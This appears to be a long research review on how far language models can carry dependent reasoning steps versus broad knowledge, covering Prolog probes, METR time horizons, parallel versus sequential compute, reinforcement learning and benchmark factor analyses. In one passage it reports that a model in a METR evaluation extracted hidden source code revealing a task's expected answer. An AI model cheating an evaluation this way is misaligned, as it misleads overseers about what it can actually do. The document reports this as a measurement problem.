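Longer chains usually come with longer prompts, so a model may fail because it can't find the right line in the text. Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim (2026), in *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog*, tried to separate the effects of chain length and prompt length. Prolog is a programming language in which a program is a list of facts and if-then rules. One rule might allow employees to use a system if they have approval and training, and another might grant approval to anyone whose identity the company has verified. The model has to decide whether a statement, such as "Alice may use the payroll system", follows from the program. The depth of a proof is the number of rules on its longest branch.

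Eight reasoning models released between February and April 2026 were tested on 2,400 problems. Half the statements were provable, so guessing scores 50%. Most models scored close to that beyond depth 10. GPT-5.5 did best and stayed accurate until depth 16, but its score dropped to 67% at depth 20, which a model could get by knowing a third of the answers and guessing the rest. Many models answered "unprovable" more often as the problems got harder. At depth 22, DeepSeek-V4-Pro rejected 97 of the 100 provable statements, usually claiming that something was missing when it was there. A Prolog interpreter solves even the largest problems in about half a second, so an agent that can run one doesn't need this skill.

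In these problems, the median prompt grew from 133 tokens at depth 0 to 62,000 at depth 22. Depth and length were so closely correlated (0.97) that a statistical analysis could hardly separate their effects. Al-Negheimish and colleagues therefore wrote 50 new programs and asked about statements at six depths within each one. The table shows the results for the four open models tested on both sets. A coefficient is the change in the log-odds of a correct answer when the factor increases by one standard deviation.

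| | **Context length** | **Proof depth** |
|---|---|---|
| **Original problems** | −1.48 | −0.15 (not significant) |
| **Several depths within one program** | −0.54 | −0.36 |

On the original problems, length seemed to explain almost everything. In the new set, length and depth both had statistically significant effects. A one-standard-deviation increase multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 0.58 for length and 0.70 for depth. The two rows can't be compared directly because the standard deviations differ between the sets.

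The accuracies are easier to interpret:

| **Proof depth** | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Original problems** | 99% | 99% | 98% | 90% | 84% | 70% |
| **Several depths within one program** | 86% | 83% | 77% | 77% | 75% | 68% |

The programs in the bottom row had a median length of about 2,600 tokens, roughly the same as an original problem of depth 10. At depth 0, where the model only has to find a fact, the longer text lowered accuracy by about 14 points. Going from depth 0 to depth 10 in the same text lowered accuracy by another 17 points. Length and depth therefore each account for about half of the overall decline.

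But this experiment doesn't separate depth from the total number of steps. Most rules have several conditions, each of which needs its own proof, so the work grows much faster than the depth. For provable statements in the original problems, the median length of the interpreter's record rose from 3 at depth 0 to about 686 at depth 10. Some of the 17 points may therefore come from having many more chances to make a mistake, not from having to do the steps in order. A better test would keep the number of steps the same and rearrange them from many short branches into one long one, as Park and colleagues did on a small scale with Countdown puzzles.

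### METR's time horizon

All these tests use artificial tasks. METR's time horizon is the best-known attempt to measure how long a realistic task AI models can complete. METR first estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, usually by paying people to do it and averaging the times of those who succeed. The model then attempts each task several times, typically six. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time, and the 50% time horizon is the human time at which that chance is 50%. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, a two-hour horizon measures how hard a task the model can do, not how long the model can work. Models are usually several times faster than people.

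| **Model** | **50% time horizon** |
|---|---|
| **GPT-5** | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| **GPT-5.2** | about 5.9 hours |
| **Claude Opus 4.6** | about 12 hours |
| **Claude Mythos Preview (early version)** | at least 16 hours |
| **GPT-6 Astra** | about a working week |

The GPT-5 figure is from August 2025, and the next three are from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. The last is from METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), as reported by The Information and repeated in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). Faisal also puts the current doubling time at about 3.6 months, compared with seven months in METR's original study.

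The trend in time horizons is more certain than the individual values. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data, allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. Cheating also makes the horizons less certain. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer to one task, and its horizon depended heavily on how METR treated such attempts.

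The compounding formula fits these results poorly. If errors came at a constant rate per minute of human work, GPT-5's 50% success rate on 137-minute tasks would imply an 80% success rate on tasks of about 44 minutes. The measured length was 25 minutes (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If success depended only on task length, fewer than one in ten of these tasks would have the same result six times in a row. Success therefore also depends heavily on other features of the task.

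One such factor is how much time people spend on things that are easy for a model. METR notes that AI agents often write code in one go and look up fewer things. A person may spend an afternoon reading about an unfamiliar library that the model already knows, which makes the task long for the person without adding many dependent steps for the model. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

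METR excludes one kind of long but shallow work. It doesn't count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could divide them up. Its typical long task is debugging a complex system, which is deep because each repair reveals the next problem. But running the program also exposes mistakes, so a model with only modest accuracy at each step can succeed if it is good at correcting itself. The time horizon combines knowledge, reliability and recovery in one number, so we can't tell from it which of them improved.

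*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* comes closer to measuring unwritten reasoning. It estimates that, without a chain of thought, Astra can complete tasks of probably 15 to 40 minutes half the time. The same researchers' earlier median forecast was that such horizons could pass 7 minutes by 2028. These tasks differ from METR's, so the estimate isn't comparable with Astra's horizon of a working week on METR's tasks.

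Some tasks are hard for reasons unrelated to the length of the chain. In the November update, models also had to design new evaluations for AI and score philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful and that the models scored the arguments less well than people did. Claude Opus 5.5 was still "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while models a year earlier had been clearly below it.

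## Thinking longer compared with trying more often

A long chain gives a model many chances to go wrong, so several short attempts at the same question may be a better use of computation. Sequential scaling means extending one chain of thought, while parallel scaling means running many separate chains and combining their answers. If there is a verifier, it can pick the best answer. Otherwise the usual method is a majority vote, which takes the most common answer.

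Each new token in a transformer is computed from all the earlier ones, so the compute needed for a chain grows roughly with the square of its length once the chain is long. Ten chains of 1,000 tokens therefore take less compute than one chain of 10,000, and they can run at the same time.

### A budget of 8,000 tokens

Suppose a model has 8,000 tokens to spend, either on one long chain or on eight chains of 1,000.

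The first problem is a calculation with 60 dependent steps of 100 tokens each. The long chain has room for all 60 and succeeds 74% of the time, assuming each step is 99.5% accurate and errors are not corrected. A short chain runs out of tokens after ten steps, so eight short chains will almost certainly all fail, leaving no correct answer for a vote or verifier to select.

The second problem takes only a few lines once the model has the right opening idea, which it finds in 20% of attempts. By the formula for pass@k, the chance that at least one of eight attempts succeeds is

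1 − (1 − 0.2)^8 = 83%

A single long attempt that sticks to its first idea still has a 20% chance.

The 83% applies only if a verifier can pick out the right answer. If the answer is chosen by vote instead, and all the failed attempts make the same mistake, the right answer wins a majority of the eight votes only about 1% of the time, which is much worse than trying once. If the wrong answers are scattered, the right one can win with far fewer than half the votes.

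A model can move on from its first idea within a long chain. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) found that after a first attempt, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 goes through cycles of reconsidering it, and compared this to sampling several answers one after another. In some cycles the model tries a new approach, but in many of the shorter ones it only rechecks an old one.

### When one long chain wins

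In *Let Me Think!*, Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025) looked for a task where many short chains can't make up for one long one. Each problem uses a network made of two separate, identical pieces. The model gets a list of connections, a starting point and two possible targets, and must say which target can be reached from the start. Guessing is right half the time.

Their first theorem compares one chain of length polynomial in the network's size with a vote among polynomially many chains of fixed length. The long chain can explore the network step by step and always find the answer. A chain of fixed length, like a single forward pass, is equivalent to a constant-depth circuit. Counting the votes also takes only constant depth, so the chains and the vote together still form a constant-depth circuit, which does hardly better than guessing. The limit on voting rests on the unproved assumption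 that such circuits can't solve every problem a computer can solve with very little memory.

Mirtaheri and colleagues got a more precise result by simplifying the model to a solver that can only look up the neighbours of one point at a time. If each piece of the network is a single path of 20 connections, nineteen lookups are always enough to answer the question, but a solver limited to nine is right exactly half the time. A vote among a thousand such solvers is no more accurate.

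The exponential gap comes from "bridge" networks, in which the solver has to choose between a short path, a long path and sometimes a dead end at every stage, without seeing which is which. A chain with room only for the shortest route has to guess right every time. In the version they used for experiments, the chance of doing so over d stages is

1 / (3 × 4^(d−1))

With five stages, a single attempt has a 1 in 768 chance of success, so about 530 attempts are needed for a 50% chance of at least one success. Each further stage multiplies the number of attempts needed by four, while a chain of reasoning that can backtrack from mistakes only has to get somewhat longer.

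The results for small transformers largely matched this prediction. On five-stage networks, a model trained to explore and backtrack always found a valid route. A model trained on the same number of tokens, but only on finished routes with the detours removed, found one 11% of the time, and a model trained on shortest routes never found one. When the researchers sampled many short chains on three-stage networks, the success rate rose about as fast as the formula for independent attempts predicts.

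Three language models with 32 billion parameters showed a similar pattern on a two-stage network. They needed roughly a thousand tokens to do noticeably better than chance, partly because they spent many of those tokens describing their plan. Voting helped only once the chains were long enough.

The researchers chose this task because it is hard to do in parallel, so it can't show how often real problems have that property. They also found that lengthening a chain helps less as it grows, and that once each chain is long enough, more attempts help more than further length. This suggests first making the chain long enough for the problem, then using any remaining compute for more chains.

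### When varied attempts win

Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is Depth All You Need?*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. By "depth" they meant feeding a model's reasoning and answer back to it and asking it to try again. By "breadth" they meant starting several times, with reworded instructions, and taking a vote, which is a form of search volume. They ran GPT-3.5 on ten sets of arithmetic, common-sense and symbol-manipulation questions, with a limit of three rounds or three paths:

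| **Method** | **Average accuracy** |
|---|---|
| **One chain of thought** | 74.5% |
| **Several chains from the same prompt, with a vote** | 79.5% |
| **Best method of repeated refinement** | 83.3% |
| **Several chains from reworded prompts, with a vote** | 85.1% |

The last method beat refinement on eight of the ten sets, tied on one and lost on one. Its lead is small, and rewording the question instead of the instructions gave 83.0%, slightly below refinement. But voting among chains from the same prompt did clearly worse, so the attempts' variety mattered as well as their number.

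A smaller test helps explain why refinement has so little advantage. Wu and colleagues took arithmetic questions that the model had first got wrong and then got right after refinement. When the model tried each question once more without access to its earlier attempt, it got about half of them right. Much of the apparent improvement from reflection therefore came from trying again.

This doesn't contradict *Let Me Think!*. Most of these questions need only a few steps, so one ordinary chain is long enough to solve them, and refinement repeats those steps instead of adding new ones. GPT-3.5 also wasn't trained to check its own reasoning at length, so we can't conclude much about reasoning models from this comparison.

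### Accuracy and the length of the chain

OpenAI introduced o1 in September 2024 as a model that does better when it thinks for longer. DeepSeek-R1 followed in January 2025, and a version trained by reinforcement learning alone learned to write longer and longer chains of reasoning. Longer thinking then became a standard way to improve a model, but it helps only up to a point.

The *Thoughtology* study sampled 50 chains from R1 on each of 30 competition problems and grouped them by length. On many problems, accuracy rose with chain length and then fell. In multiplication, R1 always succeeded with numbers of up to six digits and almost always failed beyond twelve, regardless of chain length. For numbers between those sizes, it was most accurate at a certain chain length. *Critical Thinking* (2025) found a similar peak across ten tasks and a range of models.

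Lower accuracy on longer chains doesn't prove that thinking longer causes mistakes, because a model also writes more when it is stuck. The *Thoughtology* study suggests two possible explanations for R1's results. R1 may keep following a wrong approach until it gives up, in which case the chain is long because the model is stuck. Or it may find the right answer, wrongly reject it and settle on another, in which case the extra thinking causes the mistake. The paper warns against reading its results as evidence against longer thinking, since a hard problem may still need a long chain.

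Length is a useful signal for choosing among attempts. According to *Don't Overthink it* (2025), the shortest of several chains on the same question was up to 34.5 percentage points more accurate than the longest. Picking the shortest chain is a crude substitute for a verifier, but it takes no extra computation.

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, came closer to showing whether longer thinking causes errors or only accompanies them. In one condition, they told models how much to think. In the other, they let the models decide, then ranked five answers to each question by length. One task gave models a statement like "You have an apple and an orange", added irrelevant statements about probability, and asked how many fruits there were, which was always two.

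Claude Opus 4 was nearly perfect with little or no reasoning but fell to between 85% and 90% with longer reasoning, both when it was told how long to think and when it chose for itself. For this model, the extra thinking probably caused errors. With five distractions, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30%, but only when it chose its own reasoning length, so the longer reasoning looks more like a symptom of difficulty than a cause of errors. On logic puzzles, Opus 4 and o3-mini did worse when they chose to reason longer but better when they were told to think more.

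Gema and colleagues built these tasks to expose failures, and they found that accuracy stayed high with longer reasoning on standard arithmetic tests. Their results show that longer reasoning can lower accuracy, but they don't show that it usually does.

A larger model can keep a longer chain correct, but it doesn't seem to need a shorter one. In *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, Laber, Shafi and colleagues (September 2026) tested five models smaller than R1 and trained on its output, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, on tasks such as adding up to 500 numbers. Accuracy fell roughly exponentially with the length of the list, as it would if errors compounded at a constant rate. For addition, accuracy fell by a factor of about 2.7 with every 26 extra numbers for the smallest model and every 364 for the largest. If each number counts as one step,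 this implies accuracies of about 96.3% and 99.7% per step.

Doubling the number of parameters multiplied that length by about 1.6. But larger models didn't consistently use fewer tokens in their correct answers. The five models come from one family and build on different base models, so Laber and colleagues avoid generalizing from them.

### Does reinforcement learning add reasoning?

Since April 2025, researchers have disputed whether reinforcement learning gives models new abilities or only makes them more likely to produce answers they could already find. The dispute began when Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared trained models with the base models they came from. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but when both were given tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught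 up and then solved more problems.

A later experiment by Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, shows the same crossing. These are their results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 500 competition problems, before and after a standard form of reinforcement learning:

| **Attempts per problem (k)** | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
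| **Base model, pass@k** | 64.5% | 83.8% | 90.8% | 94.0% | 96.2% |
| **After training, pass@k** | 77.5% | 84.6% | 88.3% | 91.0% | 93.0% |

The curves can cross because pass@k averages over problems. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems in 10% of attempts, and training raises the first to 80% but lowers the second to zero. With one attempt, the average success rate rises from 10% to 40%. With fifty attempts, the base model will almost certainly solve both problems, while the trained model still solves only one.

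Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the base models' success. Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on the 25 hardest school word problems it solved and found at least one valid chain for 24 of them. The base model also gave high probability to the trained model's answers, but this check covered only two problems. Training on a stronger model's output raised the success rate at every number of attempts, so the limit wasn't simply the size of the model.

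NVIDIA researchers replied with ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning) and argued that training for many more steps does expand the range of problems a model can solve. NVIDIA later presented another method, BroRL, as a way past ProRL's plateau. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) supports part of the reply, with evidence that early training may narrow this range and prolonged training may widen it.

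*MATH-Beyond* (2025) gave the claim a harder test with school competition problems that base models were unlikely to solve even in 1,024 attempts. NVIDIA's model with prolonged training did poorly on them, though it had only 1.5 billion parameters. In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) also found that the problems models could no longer solve after training outnumbered those they could newly solve.

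Chen and colleagues think the decline at high k is misleading. Training typically samples eight attempts per problem. If one of them is right, the estimated success rate is 1/8, and pass@256 is already indistinguishable from 100%. More practice on that problem can't raise pass@256, but it can make the model's answers less varied, so that it fails on other problems. In their experiment, continuing training from the fifth pass through the data to the twentieth raised pass@1 on two harder benchmarks from 37.3% to 37.7% but lowered pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%.

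They also found that some problems the base model had failed 256 times became solvable during training, although more stopped being solvable. This is weaker evidence of new ability than it sounds, because a model with a 1-in-1,000 chance of solving a problem on each attempt will fail all 256 attempts 77% of the time. Their own training method, which concentrates on problems the model hasn't yet solved, raised pass@256 by at most 0.4 points over the base model on three benchmarks. On the fourth, AIME 2025, it gained ten points, which is only three of the test's 30 questions.

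The disagreement narrows when we compare the problems each side used. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found real gains in pass@128 only when pretraining had not already covered the task heavily and the practice problems were at the edge of what the model could do. Pretraining had already covered Yue's benchmarks heavily, while the string functions that Yuan and colleagues invented met both conditions. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traces the losses to problems the base model rarely solves, where training can settle on a wrong approach before it samples the right one.

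Papers from November 2026 still mostly describe reinforcement learning as working with abilities the model already has. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that reinforcement learning changes which outputs a model favours but not how the model internally represents arithmetic errors. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) proposes teaching missing skills in an earlier stage of training, so that reinforcement learning can combine and strengthen them.

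Only making a model's existing answers more likely can still add a great deal of depth to its reasoning. A model with 95% accuracy per step completes a 200-step chain about once in 28,500 attempts, while a model with 99.9% accuracy succeeds 82% of the time. By the pass@k standard, the second model has learned nothing new, because the first would almost certainly succeed at least once in 100,000 attempts. But nobody would run the first model that often, and on many problems nobody could check the results.

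*Let Me Think!* contains a small example of this. A model trained on finished routes sometimes took a wrong turn and backtracked by accident, although its training data contained no backtracking. Mirtaheri and colleagues repeatedly trained it on its own successful attempts. After four rounds, the model could backtrack reliably, its chains had grown longer, and the share of three-stage networks for which it found a valid route had risen from 21% to 92%.

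### What models do with their thinking in a board game

A longer reasoning chain may follow one line of thought further or consider more alternatives, and we can't tell which from its length. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, separated the two in four-in-a-row, where two players take turns placing pieces on a 4 × 9 board. They chose this game because models are less likely to have memorized it than chess or Go.

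The researchers held a tournament among 27 models and analysed the 14 whose full reasoning they could read. They used GPT-5 to turn each of 9,696 chains of thought into a tree of the moves considered and the replies expected. The tree's breadth was the number of first moves the competing model considered, and its depth was the number of moves it looked ahead. Breadth here is therefore closer to the amount of search within a single chain than to the distance between ideas.

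Models that considered more first moves won more often. Once the researchers accounted for this, looking further ahead made no detectable difference. Among people, better players of this game do tend to look further ahead. The models' deepest lookahead averaged 1.8 moves, compared with an estimated four to six for people. The comparison is rough because the human figure comes from a statistical model of people's choices, not from written reasoning.

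Fourteen models is a small sample for a regression, but Chen and colleagues had stronger evidence from individual moves. They predicted each choice in two ways, once from the whole tree and once from only the positions right after each first move. The second method predicted better for every model they could fit. When exactly one method was right, it was the second in 1,236 cases and the first in 512.

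They then deleted parts of the reasoning of three models and let each model choose again. The table shows how often the move changed.

| **Reasoning about the chosen move** | **Move changed** |
|---|---|
| **All deleted** | 32–60% |
| **Only the immediate consequences kept** | 2.5–4.5% |
| **Deeper lookahead kept as well** | 2.1–3.7% |

So the written reasoning affected the choice, but the lookahead hardly did. Deleting the lookahead may not remove all of its influence, though, because a paragraph about immediate consequences could still contain a verdict that the model reached by looking ahead. Ignoring the lookahead may also be sensible if the model's predictions get less reliable with each move.

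*Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) gives two examples from a 3 × 3 board game that also cast doubt on written plans. In one, a model trained by reinforcement learning wrote a plan to force a win and chose the best possible move, but miscounted the pieces on the board in the same text. In the other, it wrote that only one square was empty when six were, but again chose the best move.

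## Whether the two abilities vary independently

Although tasks can be wide without being deep, or the reverse, models may not have two separate abilities, because whatever makes a model good at one kind of task may make it good at the other. Three kinds of evidence would suggest that the abilities are separate:

- **Scores.** Across many models, results on wide tasks and on deep tasks would vary partly on their own instead of all following one general level of ability.
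- **Interventions.** Some change to a model's design or training would improve one ability and leave the other alone, or improve it much less.
- **Mechanisms.** Different parts of the model, or different stages of training, would be responsible for each.

### One general factor

Factor analysis starts from a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. If the models that do well on one benchmark also do well on all the others, a single number per model, called the general factor, can reproduce most of the table. Each eigenvalue of the table's correlations measures the variation along one underlying dimension, and the first measures the variation along the general factor. With twelve benchmarks, the eigenvalues add up to 12. Each would be close to 1 if the benchmarks were unrelated, and the first would be 12 if they were perfectly correlated.

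Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, ran this analysis on a 6 July 2026 snapshot of a leaderboard from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The snapshot had scores on all twelve benchmarks for 96 configurations, each a model at one reasoning setting. The first eigenvalue was 9.53, or 79% of the total. The second was 0.91, well below the 1.57 that random data of the same size can produce, so only one factor passed the test. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) also found a single factor, which explained 75% of the variance among 156 models on ten benchmarks. Its scores also came from Artificial Analysis, so the two results aren't independent.

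Zhu then removed the part of each score that the model's release date predicts and fixed the number of factors at three. The table shows how strongly six of the benchmarks depend on each factor.

| **Benchmark** | **Agentic work** | **Academic knowledge** | **Hard reasoning** |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Terminal-Bench v2.1** (tasks on a command line) | 1.01 | −0.12 | 0.03 |
| **GPQA Diamond** (graduate-level science questions) | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.04 |
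| **CritPt** (research-level physics) | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.99 |
| **Humanity's Last Exam** (hard questions from many fields) | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.49 |
| **AA-Omniscience** (factual knowledge) | 0.69 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| **IFBench** (following instructions) | −0.13 | 0.86 | 0.02 |

Only the first three rows fit a neat division between long tasks, knowledge and reasoning. In the last two, a test of factual knowledge is grouped with agentic work, and a test of following instructions is grouped with academic knowledge. None of Zhu's statistical criteria selected three factors, and the hard-reasoning factor correlated at about 0.7 with each of the other two.

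The extra factors contain some information. When Zhu predicted each of four work-related benchmarks from the other eleven, a plain average explained 77% of the variance and three factors explained 81%. That gain appeared with linear prediction methods, but the plain average did better with methods based on decision trees.

Earlier analyses sometimes found more factors. In 2023, Burnell and colleagues tested 29 models and separated reasoning from comprehension and language modelling, according to a review in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026). But their comprehension factor covered deductive puzzles as well as factual knowledge, so it doesn't match the distinction between depth and breadth either.

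### Did reasoning models break the pattern?

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, argues that the general factor has weakened. On four benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variance among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among those released from September 2024, when reasoning models arrived. Krakauer describes the possible second factor as "depth of search" against "breadth of recall", and none of the other analyses comes closer to describing the two abilities.

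The later group has only four models, which Krakauer says is too few to confirm a second factor. The benchmarks on each side also match their labels poorly. GSM8K, a set of school word problems, falls on the recall side, although Kurtulush found that writing out steps raises accuracy on it by more than 50 points. By late 2024 the best models were also close to full marks on some of these tests, and small differences between scores that high are mostly noise, which lowers correlations.

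Krakauer removed the first component from the scores of 19 models on five benchmarks and found that seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. The method produces most of this effect automatically, so it is weak evidence of a trade-off between abilities. The first component weights the five benchmarks almost equally, so what is left of each model's scores has to add up to roughly zero. Five quantities of similar size that add up to zero have an average correlation of about −0.25, whatever they measure. The pairs that stayed positive are more informative. MATH was positively correlated with GPQA, and GSM8K with the programming test HumanEval, but the correlation between MATH and GPQA nearly vanished among models from mid-2024.

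### Why one factor doesn't mean one ability

Companies usually improve many things at once. A new model may have more parameters, better data and longer reinforcement learning than the one before it, so two unrelated abilities would both go up. Suppose that a score on each of two tests is the sum of general progress and something specific to that test, and that general progress has four times the variance of each specific part. The correlation between the tests is then

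4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8

which is close to the average correlation of 0.79 that Zhu found. Among models released in the same month, general progress varies less. If its variance is only half that of each specific part, the correlation falls to 0.5 / (0.5 + 1), or 0.33, although the tests and the abilities are the same as before.

Zhu's general factor closely followed release date. Removing the date trend lowered its share of the common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%, but with so few models, the true drop could be zero or twice as large. A strong general factor remained in any case. Some of that could still be shared progress, since a well-funded company's models can be better at everything than others released on the same date.

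These benchmarks provide little evidence about breadth. Humanity's Last Exam covers many fields, but a model can do well on it by knowing each field separately. None of the twelve requires a model to link fields that are rarely connected, or even to combine randomly chosen skills, as Skill-Mix does.

### Counting identical symbols

A simple test comes closer to finding something that general ability doesn't account for. In *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, Dai and Fan (2026) showed 205 models a row of identical symbols and asked how many there were. They defined a model's counting capacity as the length up to which it gives the exact number more than half the time. The median capacity was 50 symbols and the highest was 627.

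Dai and Fan compared this counting capacity with 66 benchmarks. Its correlation with Humanity's Last Exam was only 0.24, and general ability accounted for its correlation of 0.60 with GPQA Diamond. Its correlation with METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, was still 0.74 after they controlled for an index of general capability. That result is based on 24 models, but it remained statistically significant after they corrected for the number of benchmarks tested. It is less clear whether counting helps predict a new model's time horizon. Adding it to the index raised the share of variance explained from 81% to 90% for models from developers left out of the fitting, but zero was well within the uncertainty range for this gain.

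Counting capacity isn't a measure of depth, because counting is a shallow task in the sense of complexity theory. A circuit with majority gates can do it in a fixed number of levels. Dai and Fan think it tests whether a model can maintain a running summary that no single token records. Their results with written reasoning support a distinction of this kind. In 77 models that could run with reasoning on or off, turning it on used 224 times as many tokens in the median case and left the median capacity unchanged. They also had models track four objects through a series of swaps, much like the shuffled cups. Reasoning raised the number of swaps that 12 of 13 models could follow, by a median factor of 4.6. A model can write down where an object is after the third swap and find its place again, which it can't do with the thirtieth of two hundred identical symbols.

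So the horizon may depend on more than general ability, and the other factor doesn't seem to be the kind of depth that written steps provide.

### Deep knowledge of one field

In *DepthCharge*, Sheppert (2026) asked five unnamed commercial models increasingly specialised questions about medicine, constitutional law, ancient Rome and quantum computing. Each new question followed up something the model had mentioned in a correct answer. The model could answer each question from memory, so the depth this test measures is how detailed the model's knowledge is, not how many dependent steps it can carry out.

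Sheppert's score multiplies the accuracies at successive levels, as in the compounding formula, and adds up the products. It ranged from 3.45 to 7.55, although overall accuracy ranged only from 73% to 87%. The best model in medicine scored 7.55 in that field and 5.33 in quantum computing. Another model scored higher in quantum computing (6.21) but much lower in medicine (4.85).

Sheppert concludes that the models' rankings depend on the field. The differences in medicine are large enough to support this, but in ancient Rome the top four models scored within 0.6 of one another. Sheppert estimates a standard error of about 0.3 for a single score, so the order of those four is unreliable. One model came last in all four fields, as we would expect if there were a general factor. Five models are far too few to separate general from specific knowledge. Uneven knowledge would still matter for breadth,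 because a model needs to know both fields well to connect them.

### Changing the design of the model

Experiments on small models avoid the problem that companies improve everything together. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models from scratch on artificial tasks, each meant to isolate one ability. The models had to answer without writing out any steps. Four of the five tasks matter here:

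| **Task** | **What the model has to do** | **Ability** |
|---|---|---|
| **Depo** | Follow a given number of links from one item to the next | Depth |
| **Brevo** | List everything that an item depends on, directly or indirectly, in a workable order | "Breadth" |
| **Capo** | Recall details about invented people | Stored knowledge |
| **Mano** | Work out an arithmetic expression using memorised tables | Manipulating stored knowledge |

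Breadth in Brevo means handling many parallel dependencies within one problem. The prompt contains all of them, so the model doesn't have to connect anything it learned separately. The task is hard because the model has to work out the whole order before it can write the first item.

Allen-Zhu first tested Canon layers, a small addition to the transformer that mixes the information at each token with that of its neighbours. These layers increased reasoning depth by 200% to 400%, but increased the breadth tested in Brevo and the length of expression a model could handle in Mano by only about 30% each.

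A second comparison, between linear models and transformers, separates the two abilities most clearly. Linear models compress the text they have read into a memory of fixed size, while transformers can look back at every token. With Canon layers in both, the linear models stored about 40% more knowledge, but the transformers reasoned two to four times as deeply. If a single ability determined both results, the same design would have done better on both. The linear models had more than enough memory, and Allen-Zhu traced their weaker reasoning to errors that build up as they compress and retrieve information.

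Stored knowledge, however, is only one part of breadth. In the knowledge test, the models were trained on each biography only 100 times, so the test partly measures how quickly a design memorises. The results also come mainly from small models and artificial data. When Allen-Zhu trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on ordinary text, random variation hid many of the differences between designs, and every design failed even the simplest two-hop questions.

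### Changing whether the model writes its steps

Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026), in *Boule or Baguette?*, varied the task and the method of answering together. They built a set of 23 million statements in propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if", with proofs in Lean. They fine-tuned some models to write a proof before answering true or false and others to answer immediately. They trained all the models on statements with shorter proofs and tested them on statements with longer ones.

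In this study, depth is the number of steps in the proof, and breadth is the number of different statements of a given size. Breadth therefore measures variety, which differs from both Brevo's parallel dependencies and links between distant fields. Round loaves stand for broad, shallow tasks, and baguettes for narrow, deep ones.

The models that wrote proofs generally did better on the broad tasks, but the models that answered at once did better on the deep ones, by as much as 50 percentage points. This seems to contradict the theorems showing that written steps add depth, but the deepest statements had proofs that can grow exponentially, and the models often failed to finish writing them. The count of steps also included dead ends, so it measures the length of a particular search more than the number of dependent steps the problem needs. One of the two "deep" groups only required checking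 whether a proposition appears in a list, which a model can do in parallel. Tong and colleagues also trained their models on fixed proofs, whereas reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning can develop their own way of working.

To study the effect of size, Tong and colleagues used a simpler task in a one-layer transformer. Symbols formed separate branches, and the model had to say whether one symbol led to another. Depth was the length of a branch, and breadth was the number of branches. This is what doubling the width of the model allowed:

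| | **Number of branches** | **Length of a branch** |
|---|---|---|
| **Answering at once** | 4 times as many | 2 times as long |
| **Listing the branch first** | 4 times as many | 1.4 times as long |

These figures describe how well the model fitted its training examples. On pairs further apart than any in training, accuracy stayed high as branches were added if the model listed the branch first, but fell quickly if it answered immediately. A given increase in width therefore lets the model handle a larger increase in variety than in depth, and writing out the steps changes the ratio between the two. This is evidence that the demands of variety and depth scale differently, although both depend on the same width.

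### Knowledge and reasoning inside one model

Several studies try to split knowledge from reasoning in ordinary language models. Yang, Gao and Wu, in *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, asked 15 models multiple-choice questions twice, once for an immediate answer and once with written reasoning. They treated immediate accuracy as knowledge and the change after reasoning as the contribution of reasoning. Three of their results on MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, show the idea:

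| **Model** | **Immediate answer** | **With reasoning** |
|---|---|---|
| **Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters** | 53.9% | 50.0% |
| **Qwen, 32 billion parameters** | 79.5% | 81.1% |
| **QwQ, 32 billion parameters** | 77.7% | 85.6% |

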